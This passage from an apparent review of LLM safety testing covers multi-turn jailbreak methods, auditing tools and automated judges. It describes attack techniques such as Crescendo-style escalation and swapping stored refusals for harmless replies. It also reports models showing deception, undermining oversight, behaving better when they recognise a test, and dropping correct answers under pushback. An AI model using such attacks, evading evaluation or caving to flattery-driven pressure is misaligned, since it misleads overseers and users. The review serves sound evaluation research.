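Retraining the target during the search may also delay repetition, because a message stops earning rewards once the target has learned to resist it. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), retraining delayed the loss of variety, but the difference between the experimental groups had disappeared by the 24th iteration. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as the success rate throughout training, which would at least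 let a developer notice when a tester starts to repeat itself.

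## How are failures found that need several turns?

Even a varied set of single messages misses some failures, because a model's reply depends on the whole conversation. A dialogue model generates text that continues the conversation, so its earlier replies affect its later ones. For example, if a chatbot has already joined in with two cruel jokes, a third would fit the conversation.

A harmful aim can also emerge gradually. Questions about when a neighbour is at work, whether they own a dog and how their back door locks are harmless one at a time, but together they suggest a burglary. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that many safety measures are most reliable when a single message makes the harmful intent explicit. To find failures where the intent emerges over several messages, a tester has to search over whole conversations. The same is true of contradictions,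 because they always involve an earlier claim.

### Two models in conversation

Perez and colleagues used Gopher as the tester, writing the user's lines, and its chatbot version as the target, in conversations of up to 16 turns, or eight each. The tester's instruction described a user who tries to provoke the chatbot subtly, without being too toxic. The tester's input for each message included the conversation so far, but no score from the judge.

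The team generated 4,000 conversations with each of four methods. The first used only the instruction. The second started with a question from the earlier set of half a million, and the third added two example conversations in which crowdworkers had drawn at least seven offensive replies. The fourth was a control without provocation, in which Gopher wrote both sides using the chatbot's usual introduction.

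All three adversarial methods tended to elicit offensive replies more often as the conversation went on. Some conversations started harmlessly and turned offensive later, so testing only the opening questions would have missed these failures. Xu and colleagues had seen a similar rise when crowdworkers provoked the replies.

The control is important because the judge was trained on those crowdworkers' conversations and might have become more likely to flag replies that come later in a conversation. That bias would also have raised the number of flags in the control conversations, but Perez and colleagues report the increase only for the adversarial methods.

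They also found that the longer a conversation had been offensive without a break, the more likely the next utterance was to be offensive. They recommend ending such conversations as early as possible. This would help if the earlier replies were causing the later ones, but the subject might be causing both. If a conversation has produced six offensive replies in a row, its subject would probably draw a seventh even from a chatbot with no memory of the first six.

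### Changing only the history

One way to separate these explanations is to keep the last message fixed and change what came before it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, did this with conversations that had led a model to comply with a harmful request. When they shuffled the earlier exchanges, the model complied much less often, although the content was the same. Cutting the history short also reduced compliance, as did inserting a refusal, especially late in the conversation or in place of the opening exchange.

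The conversation history therefore affects the reply, and a model's own refusals make further refusals more likely. But more history isn't always more effective, since the model complied less often when it was given the last two exchanges than when it was given only the last one.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta assistant, matched a pattern that accompanies refusals. The value was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the test conversation, and about zero by the third. Nearly all of the drop came with the first turn, so the model's resistance didn't wear down gradually. Li and colleagues note that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also produce low values, so a low value may mean only that a message no longer looks like a harmful request.

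### How current tests run a conversation

Current systems add a planner and a judge to the two speakers. The planner chooses a general approach, such as a type of user and a sequence of topics. A tester model plays that user. After each reply, the judge scores the result and a controller decides what to do next. If $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation before turn $t$ and $e_{t-1}$ is the judge's latest feedback, one turn consists of

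$$x_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, e_{t-1}), \qquad y_t \sim p_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad e_t = \text{judge}(y_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the tester's message and $y_t$ the target's reply. The controller can then continue, reword the last message, return to an earlier point, or stop. In many systems, one language model does several of these jobs.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested whether nine open models of up to 72 billion parameters would help with fraud, market abuse and other financial misconduct. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that can include images in its messages.

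| Study | What the tester receives | When the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Dimino and colleagues | The conversation and the judges' reasons for their verdict | At the first harmful reply, or after five rounds |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | The conversation, plus a record of which earlier openings worked | After three turns |
| Li and colleagues | The conversation and a score from 1 to 5 | At a score of 5, or after seven turns |

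FERRET learns mainly from one conversation to the next. It writes an opening message for a given safety policy, records whether the target's reply broke the policy, and uses a sample of these records when it writes the next opening. It then extends each opening into a full conversation. FERRET succeeded in 21.7% of its conversations with Llama Maverick, 18.7% with GPT-4o and 15.3% with Claude Haiku. GOAT, an earlier method that also holds conversations but keeps no record of openings, succeeded in 18.1%, 15.2% and 13.8% with the same three models.

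The choice of records affected the success rate more than the choice between FERRET and GOAT. When FERRET was given only openings that had worked, its success rate against Llama Maverick rose from 21.7% to 33.0%. Mehrabi and colleagues compare these versions by success rate alone, so the increase may have come partly from repeating a few good openings.

Ending the conversation at the first harmful reply saves computing time, but it also means that a single false alarm counts as a failure. As with the contradiction detectors, longer conversations give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Dimino and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring two of three judges to agree. Their judges also read any reasoning the target shows, so the target can fail even if its final answer is harmless.

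### More turns or more attempts?

A five-turn conversation gives the tester five chances to succeed, so a higher failure rate doesn't prove that the earlier turns made the later ones more effective. In the finance study, 989 single messages drew harmful replies between 53.3% and 91.7% of the time, depending on the target. After up to five rounds, the range was 80.1% to 99.5%. Only requests that had not yet succeeded went on to another round, so these rates could not fall.

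For the target that resisted best at first, Nemotron-3-Nano, the rate rose from 53.3% to 95.9%. Five independent attempts with a 53.3% chance each would succeed at least once about 97.8% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.533)^5 \approx 0.978$$

So the increase is no larger than independent attempts could produce. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. Dimino and colleagues didn't run a proper control, which would send five different wordings of each request, each in a new conversation. They also gave every target a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) asking for frank explanations of financial crime, which helps explain why even the single messages worked so often.

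Dimino and colleagues also conclude that harmful replies became more severe over the rounds, based on a score that combines severity, disclaimers and agreement among the judges. But this score also gets worse when harmful replies become more frequent, so it can't establish that individual replies became more dangerous.

In the FERRET study, whether extra turns find more failures than separate one-turn conversations depends on who judges the replies. According to the automatic judge, attacks on Llama Maverick succeeded in 13.7% of one-turn conversations and 21.7% of three-turn conversations. Three independent one-turn conversations would have produced at least one success 36% of the time, so a developer might have done better to start three new conversations. Human experts found violations in only 6% of a sample of one-turn conversations, but in 27.4% of those with three turns. At the 6% rate,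 three independent attempts would produce at least one success only 17% of the time, so by the experts' count the extra turns did more than provide extra attempts. However, the 6% represents just 15 of 250 conversations, and only one person rated each conversation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of extra attempts by giving five published methods a smaller budget. Under their original settings, the methods could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target for each harmful request. The smaller budget allowed 10, with no more than three retries per turn and no fresh starts. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

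| Method | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

CoA, ActorBreaker and XTeaming succeeded much less often with the smaller budget, so part of their original advantage came from making more attempts. The smaller budget hardly affected FITD and Crescendo. FITD's high success rate depended on a lenient judge, and the method fell to last place when three judges had to agree. Crescendo ranked last under the original settings but second under the strictest ones.

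The two leading methods under the strictest conditions, XTeaming and Crescendo, write each message after reading the target's latest reply, while the others plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that responding to the target may explain why these two do better. They also combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with XTeaming's way of revising them and managing the conversation, and the combination beat both original methods on 19 of 21 targets. This supports the idea that a good conversation matters, but all of these methods use several turns, so the comparison doesn't measure how much better they are than single messages.

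*MultiBreak* (2026) compares conversations with single messages, allowing one attempt per request in each format, and finds more failures with conversations. But a separate program wrote the single messages, so the difference may come from the quality of the writing as well as the number of turns.

The clearest estimate comes from Li and colleagues, who removed the conversation history from their own system. The tester could still make repeated attempts, but the target received each message without the earlier ones. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full system succeeded with 94% of requests, compared with roughly 70% without the history. Repeated attempts alone therefore accounted for most of the successes, and the history added about 24 percentage points.

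Even this estimate could overstate how much an unaltered conversation history contributes. When the target refuses, Li and colleagues' program replaces the refusal in the stored conversation with a harmless reply, so the history the target later receives contains no refusal. Someone who uses a model through a programming interface can often do the same, because their software sends the history with each message, but a person typing into an ordinary chat window usually can't.

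### Varying the scenario

All of these systems begin with a particular request or safety policy. Open-ended auditing tools also vary the target's situation. They can make the target a customer service assistant in one run and an office assistant with access to company email in another, to test whether its behaviour changes.

A developer starts Petri, one such tool, with a seed instruction, a short description of something to investigate. An auditor model then builds a scenario and talks to the target. According to Anthropic, which created the tool, the auditor can do the following:

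- send messages and set the target's system prompt;
- invent tools, such as a search function, and write the results they return;
- return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else;
- write the beginning of the target's reply;
- end the conversation.

A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on several scales. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a trial with 111 seed instructions and 14 leading models. The tool found cases of deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with misuse. Some of these involve actions as well as words, so a test that covers only the target's answers to a user would miss them.

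Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute and includes more than 170 seeds.

Petri suits a broad search for unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, measures one chosen behaviour in more detail. As Anthropic describes it, one agent works out what the behaviour involves, and another writes scenarios that might bring it out. Each scenario specifies the user, the system prompt and the setting. A third agent plays the user and supplies the results of any tool calls. A judge then scores each transcript, and a final model analyses all the transcripts together.

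Bloom reports an elicitation rate, which is the share of runs whose score exceeds a threshold. This rate depends on the threshold chosen. For example, if ten runs score 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the rate is 50% with a threshold of 5 and 20% with a threshold of 7. Anthropic therefore also lets developers report the average score and other summaries of the distribution.

New scenarios make it harder for a developer to accidentally train a model on the test, but they make results harder to compare. If two models are tested on different scenarios, one may have a lower failure rate because its scenarios were easier. Running both models on the same scenarios removes this problem, and repeating the comparison on a newly generated set would show whether the difference persists.

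### How realistic are the simulated users?

Simulated users have several advantages over real ones, such as advice from three judges, which hardly any real user would have. Dimino and colleagues' tester receives an explanation of why each attempt failed. Petri's auditor can undo a message that went badly and can write text as if it were the target. The methods in Zhang and colleagues' study could originally exchange up to 50 messages and replies to pursue one request, and few people would be that persistent.

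Simulated users can also be less capable or less natural than people. About a quarter of Perez and colleagues' conversations ended early because Gopher wrote two line breaks in a row, which the program treated as the end of the dialogue. Current simulated users write much better, but they may not make the same mistakes as real users, change the subject as often or become upset in the same way. Mehrabi, Dimino, Li and their colleagues all measure how often the simulated user succeeds, which doesn't show how closely it resembles a person.

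An unrealistic user can still expose a real fault. If a target explains how to commit fraud, the explanation is equally harmful whether a person or a program asked for it. The lack of realism is a bigger problem for the failure rate, which doesn't predict the rate even among malicious users unless they behave like the tester.

A low failure rate is also hard to apply to real use because the tests are short. FERRET's conversations have three turns, and Li and colleagues' have at most seven. Harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, are unlikely to develop in so few turns.

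Developers could check how realistic simulated conversations are by asking people to tell them apart from real ones, used with the users' permission. A more useful check would be to replay the opening of real conversations, let the simulated user continue, and compare its messages with what the person wrote next. Human testers also work over several turns and avoid some of these problems, but they know they are taking part in a test.

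### When the target recognises the test

The target may also work out that it is being tested. IT Brief Australia's report on Petri describes this as a long-standing problem in alignment testing, since a model that notices signs of an evaluation may change its behaviour. The many possible signs in a simulated scenario include a company name that sounds invented, a search tool that returns exactly the incriminating document the story needs, and a user who brings up a moral dilemma in the second message.

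If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Let $a$ be the share of tests that the target recognises, $f_1$ its failure rate in those tests, and $f_0$ its failure rate in the rest. The developer measures

$$f = a f_1 + (1-a) f_0$$

Suppose the target recognises 80% of the tests and never fails them, but fails 5% of the others. The measured failure rate is 1%, while users in the same situations would see failures 5% of the time. If the next version recognises 96% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, a fifth of the earlier rate, although the rate for users is still 5%.

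Tests can also overstate how unsafe a model is, because the model might decide that a scenario is fictional and go along with a request that it would refuse from a real user. A high failure rate in an implausible scenario therefore needs checking too, though investigating a false alarm does less harm than releasing a dangerous model.

Some models write out their reasoning, and a judge can check it for remarks about being tested. The developer can then compare failure rates in transcripts with and without such remarks. This comparison isn't fully reliable, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that prompt such remarks may differ in other ways from those that don't.

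A better experiment would run the same scenarios twice, once as written and once with the suspicious details removed. If failures become more common in the second version, the model's recognition of the test was probably hiding some of them in the first. If the rate stays the same, that is some evidence that those details weren't affecting the result, but the model could still have recognised both versions as tests from other signs that were left in.

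## How easily do current assistants contradict themselves?

Early consistency tests checked whether a chatbot kept to its invented biography, for instance whether it still claimed to have a dog ten turns later. An assistant has no biography unless someone gives it one, so researchers now mostly test whether it abandons an answer, a stated view or an assigned role.

Researchers still use the older kind of test when a model plays a character. In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) used dialogues with characters such as a knight and a seagull, each with a written background, and had two large language models score the consistency of the replies. They also trained a small model on three sets of about 10,000 conversations. The version trained on the most consistent conversations gave the most consistent replies.

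An assistant that openly withdraws an answer doesn't contradict itself in the sense defined earlier, even if it should have kept the answer. The studies below count changes of answer whether or not the assistant acknowledges them, so they measure reversals, which only partly overlap with contradictions.

### Asking, pushing back and asking again

The basic test has four steps:

1. A program asks a question and records the answer.
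2. It pushes back without offering new evidence, for example with "Are you sure?"
3. It records the answer again, and asks for a final one if the reply is unclear.
4. It compares the two answers.

The reversal rate is the share of answers that change. It should be split by whether the first answer was right, because changing a wrong answer may correct an error. Suppose an assistant answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and a program challenges every answer:

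| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 80 | 20 |
| Answers that change | 24 (30%) | 10 (50%) |
| Right after the challenge | 56 | 6 |

The overall reversal rate is 34%. Four of the ten wrong answers that the assistant changed are still wrong, because it picked another wrong option. The assistant changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but accuracy still falls from 80% to 62% because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

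In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 short conversations with ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, using seven tasks and five ways of challenging a model's answer. All ten models changed some of their answers when challenged. On average, they changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-4 changed only 13%, while Claude 1.3 changed 62%.

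The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 24% of answers, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57%. Laban and colleagues count a challenge in which the simulated user claimed a PhD in linguistics among the successful appeals to authority. But it changed 47% of answers, fewer than nearly the same disagreement did without the PhD, so the disagreement probably caused most of these changes.

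### Eight kinds of pressure

These models are long out of date, and a single challenge is a short test. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) extended the test to eight rounds with six later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their eight messages include "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise, a claim that most people disagree, and a suggested wrong answer. In one experiment they repeated the same message throughout the conversation, and in another they used all eight in random order.

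Repeating one follow-up message had little effect on accuracy, but mixing the messages caused larger drops. GPT-4o began with 78% of its answers right and averaged 71% over the follow-up rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began at 85% but averaged only 63%. A model's accuracy on single questions was therefore a poor guide to how well it kept its answers.

The researchers also told GPT-4o what kind of user to expect. Its average accuracy fell to 64% when its instructions described a friendly user, but stayed at about 71% when they described an adversarial one. This may be because a friendly setting makes agreement seem more appropriate.

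Li and colleagues score each conversation with a measure called position-weighted consistency:

$$\text{PWC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i \gamma^i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer in round $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Early rounds count for more, on the view that early mistakes do more damage.

Because $\gamma$ is less than one half, each round outweighs all later rounds combined. Take $\gamma = 0.4$ and two conversations that begin with a right answer. In the first, the assistant wavers in the first follow-up round and is right in the next two, which gives $1 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 1.22$. In the second, it holds firm in the first follow-up round and is wrong in the next two, which gives $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$. The second conversation scores higher even though it ends with a wrong answer, so the score is best read alongside the final accuracy.

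### When does the first reversal come?

*Firm or Fickle?* also reports the average round in which an answer first changes. Conversations in which the answer never changes have no such round, so the average depends on an arbitrary number assigned to them.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, avoids this problem. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses it to measure the time until the first wrong answer after a right one. If the answer is still right after eight rounds, the analysis records only that any failure would come later, which statisticians call censoring.

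The hazard $h(t)$ is the probability of failing in round $t$ for a conversation that has lasted until then. The survival curve $S(t)$ shows the share of conversations that have not failed by the end of that round:

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(u)\big)$$

Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail in the first round, and 18 of the remaining 90 fail in the second. The hazard rises from 10% to 20%, and the survival curve falls from 90% to $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$. Two assistants with the same number of failures after eight rounds can have very different curves, and the one that fails earlier is worse for users who push back only once.

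The study used the same eight messages with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. In a held-out group of 140 conversations, 88 (63%) failed within eight rounds, and the average failure came at round 5.7. A statistical model of failure risk raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the failing conversations, typically two rounds ahead. It also raised an alert in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. The study tested it only on finished conversations, so it is unknown whether a warning could have prevented any failures.

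Li and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes in meaning between consecutive user messages greatly increase the hazard. But the messages came from eight fixed templates and the question never changed, so the size of each change depended mostly on which template followed which. The result may show only that some templates, or some sequences of them, work better than others.

The paper also reports that cumulative drift, the sum of all these changes, protects a conversation from failure. This sum can only grow, so longer conversations tend to have more of it. That may explain some of the apparent protection, although part of the analysis compares conversations at the same round. The paper also puts the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift in a high-risk group that failed sooner, which is hard to reconcile with protection.

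### Switching back and forth

A first reversal need not be the last. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, treat an assistant as switching between two states, right and wrong. If a right answer becomes wrong with probability $p$ in each round, and a wrong one becomes right with probability $q$, the accuracy $a_t$ changes as follows:

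$$a_{t+1} = (1-p)\,a_t + q\,(1-a_t)$$

Suppose each round of questioning makes an assistant abandon a correct answer with probability $p$ and correct a wrong one with probability $q$. As the rounds continue, its accuracy approaches $q/(p+q)$. If $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 5%, an assistant that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 73% after one round and eventually to about 33%.

This model also shows that equally accurate assistants can differ in how often they change their answers. Long-run accuracy is 50% whether $p$ and $q$ are both 1% or both 50%, but the assistant changes about 1% of its answers each round in the first case and about half in the second.

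The team repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns, mainly with two small models. On mathematics problems, repeating "You are wrong" reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41% to a low of 29%, and GPT-4.1-nano's from 32% to a low of 19%. When the team repeated the question to Gemini nine times instead, its accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, so the pressure seems to have caused most of the fall.

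On a very hard exam, GPT-4.1-nano initially scored about 10% and gained roughly two points after pushback. When most answers are wrong, even random switching will sometimes produce a right one. A rise in accuracy after pushback is therefore weak evidence that a model has re-evaluated its answer and detected the error.

He and colleagues also tested models' stated views, using survey questions on which people around the world disagree. These questions have no right answer, so the team treated each model's first choice as the reference. The models again moved away from their first choices under pressure, even though the repeated messages contained no argument for reconsidering.

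The two-state model predicted accuracy on the tenth turn well, with errors of 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini after repeated "Think again" messages. But it assumes the chance of switching stays the same however often the user has already pushed back. The long-run figures rely on that assumption far beyond the turns the team observed, and the study gives no error bars.

### Do reasoning models hold firm?

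Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so one might expect them to defend a right answer better. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine of them on 700 multiple-choice questions. After each right answer, the program sent the eight messages from *Firm or Fickle?* in random order. The following shares come from the study's counts:

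| Model | Right at first | Changed to a wrong answer at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52% |

All nine reasoning models except Claude 4.5 had significantly better position-weighted scores than GPT-4o. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in age, size and training. The tenfold range among the reasoning models suggests that other parts of their training matter at least as much.

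Claude 4.5 also had the most right answers to begin with, but that can't explain the gap, even though some may have been to harder questions on which any model would be less certain. It answered 86 more questions correctly than GPT-5.1, and even if it had reversed all 86 of those answers, 261 reversals would remain.

Many of the reversals were temporary. In half of Claude 4.5's cases, the model gave wrong answers for at least two rounds and then corrected itself. In another 94 cases, it switched back and forth at least three times. A user who stopped asking before the model returned to the right answer would still leave with a wrong one.

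Several models had higher average accuracy in the follow-up rounds than they did initially. Li and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra rounds to recover from errors. But the program challenged only right answers, so the follow-up figure leaves out every question the model first got wrong. GPT-5.1, for example, initially answered 578 of 700 questions correctly (83%), and its 99% follow-up accuracy covers only those 578.

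Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the first or second most effective message against every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. The researchers attribute half of all failures to self-doubt and social conformity. However, they assigned these labels largely according to the message used, and five of the eight messages fall into those two categories. If all eight messages were equally effective, those five would account for 62.5% of the failures tied to a particular message, which is close to the observed 61%.

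In *Firm or Fickle?*, adding a numerical estimate of the model's confidence to each earlier answer in the conversation raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 71% to 75%, but the same method didn't help reasoning models. They were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so the estimates carried little information. With GPT-5.1, random numbers did slightly better than real estimates, though all the results were within one percentage point of one another.

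### Contradictions across related questions

An assistant can also contradict itself without any pressure. Salla and colleagues, whose solver-based check for contradictions appeared earlier, asked five open models groups of related questions about short case files. Answering directly, the models got 74% to 80% of the questions right, but only 46% to 56% of the groups had answers that could all be true together.

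In one scheduling example, a model answers that two meetings can overlap and later answers that the room's capacity limit is respected. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but the room is too small for both meetings at once. Asking each question 20 times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by about six points, but the share of consistent groups rose only to between 53% and 63%.

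These percentages are only a rough guide to conversation because, in both the direct and the 20-sample tests, the model answered each question without seeing its other answers. An assistant that could see them might notice a conflict or build on an early mistake. The paper also gives two baseline accuracies for DeepSeek-R1, 80% and 68%, without explaining the difference.

### Drifting out of a role

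Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the role or manner it is supposed to keep. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. A trained tendency to please the user may also contribute.

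Drift is hard to measure because asking a model about its role reminds it of that role. *SPASM* (2026) avoids this by using a program to put the same questions about the role to a separate copy of the conversation before each turn. The program then measures how far the embeddings of the answers have moved from those at the start. A single changed detail may barely change an embedding, so this method is better suited to detecting a general change of character than an exact contradiction.

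Drift also depends on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activations of three models in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per topic. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when they discussed coding or writing. They drifted much further from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware.

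However, *ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer coding sessions, including one with 9,643 steps, and found drift in models from several developers. Among 23 models from 10 organisations, some drifted strongly and others hardly at all, with reasoning models in both groups. Compressing the earlier conversation, which coding tools do to save space, didn't reliably restore the model's original character.

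Much of this drift is in identity and tone. A model can become more casual over a long session without contradicting anything it said, so drift rates can't be used as contradiction rates.

### Fixed challenges and adaptive search

In all the pushback studies described here, researchers wrote or generated the challenges in advance. The program may repeat a message, shuffle the order or insert a wrong option, but it never uses the assistant's reply to decide what to send next. *Firm or Fickle?* lists this as a limitation, and the 2026 study of reasoning models acknowledges that it didn't cover adaptive attackers. Salla and colleagues also used fixed questions. *The Assistant Axis* used a language model to play the user, but to observe drift in different kinds of conversation rather than to search for contradictions.

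Yu and Sagae's tester learned to provoke contradictions, but only from BlenderBot. More recently, *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves. Under its proposal, a model would receive a rule and write an input intended to make itself break that rule. Developers would run the input on the same model and keep it if it succeeded. The rule could forbid contradictions, although the search would then have to cover whole conversations.

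The reversal rates therefore show how assistants respond to a small set of stock phrases. GPT-OSS kept 95% of its right answers through eight of them, but a tester that read the model's explanation and attacked the weakest step might get it to abandon many more. For unsafe replies, CART found more failures by adapting its messages than by replaying a fixed list, and the same could well be true of contradictions.

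Developers can also easily train a model to resist fixed phrases. When Laban and colleagues trained a small model on artificial FlipFlop-style conversations, it lost less than half as much accuracy as before. A newer assistant with a low reversal rate may have become better at judging objections, or it may have learned only to resist familiar ones. A test that mixed good objections with empty ones would help distinguish these explanations, because an assistant should give way to the good ones.

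The pushback studies also make contradictions easy to avoid in one respect, because they challenge the assistant soon after its answer and on the same question. An adaptive tester could instead get the assistant to make a claim, move on to other subjects, and return twenty turns later with a question whose answer depends on that claim. It could try many such questions and follow up on those that produced a slight change. This would test for unacknowledged contradictions, which a user is less likely to notice than an apology and a new answer.

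## How far can automated judges be trusted?

An automated judge's mistakes can distort a test in two ways. First, the measured failure rate will usually be too high if the judge flags harmless replies, or too low if it passes unsafe ones. This can happen in any automated test, even one with a fixed list of messages. Second, a tester that learns from the judge's scores may get better at triggering the judge's mistakes instead of the target's failures. The developer can then be left with a long list of replies wrongly marked as failures.

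### Eight judges and the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. In 23 of them, the researchers gave no definition of harm. In another 23 they adopted one from earlier work, in 18 they left the decision to an existing model, and in only five did they write their own. (Some papers combined these approaches.)

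The team then compared eight judges from these papers. They sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, to two small Meta assistants, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each request included an added string of characters found by GCG, a white-box search. The first author read all 1,040 replies and labelled 48 (4.6%) as failures.

The simplest judge, refusal matching, flags any reply that contains none of 37 phrases such as "I'm sorry". Three others are trained classifiers, and the remaining four are GPT-4o with different instructions. The table gives their errors, and the share of correct flags follows from the counts:

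| Judge | Failures missed, of 48 | False alarms | Flags that are right | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 7 | 27 | 60% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 76% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 63% | 0.71 |
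| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 83% | 0.81 |

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and has the same scale as the Fleiss's kappa described earlier. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Refusal matching agreed with the human labels on 96.7% of the replies. But both marked most replies as harmless, so they would have agreed on 89.5% even if the flags had been assigned at random. Kappa is therefore $(0.967 - 0.895)/(1 - 0.895)$, or about 0.69. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the labels on 92% of the replies, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%.

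The measured failure rate for one model's 520 replies ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. A judge's overall rate can also be right only because its errors cancel out. The GPT-4o judge that used a scale without criteria missed 16 failures and raised 16 false alarms, so its rate matched the human one even though a third of its flags were wrong.

Two automated judges ranked Llama-2 and Llama-3 in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier found failures in 4.4% of Llama-2's replies and 1.9% of Llama-3's, while OpenAI Moderation found 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the difference found by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and it came largely from false alarms. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator considered harmless,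 and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. The measured failure rate also depends on the cutoff. The GPT-4o judge without criteria scored replies from 1 to 5, and the share of replies counted as failures fell from 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 to 1.3% with a cutoff of 5.

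The judges did agree on large differences. All eight rated a second attack, which disables a model's refusals by altering its internal activations, as far more effective than GCG.

One person supplied all the human labels, so kappa measures agreement with that person, not with the truth. Given how often raters disagree, a second annotator would probably have labelled some of the 48 differently. The sole annotator wrote the criterion after a trial run and couldn't always check whether an unfamiliar claim was false. The requests were all in English, both target models are old, and the four sets of GPT-4o instructions differ in more than their criteria. The review covers only published papers that describe their work as red teaming.

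### How many flags are right?

Of the 48 labelled failures, refusal matching missed 7 and caught 41. It also raised 27 false alarms, so 41 of its 68 flags (60%) were right. As explained earlier, that share falls as failures become rarer. Refusal matching caught 85% of the failures and flagged 2.7% of the harmless replies. If those two rates stayed the same, its results would change with the true failure rate as follows:

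| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.3% | 89% |
| 4.6% | 6.5% | 60% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 2.8% | 3% |

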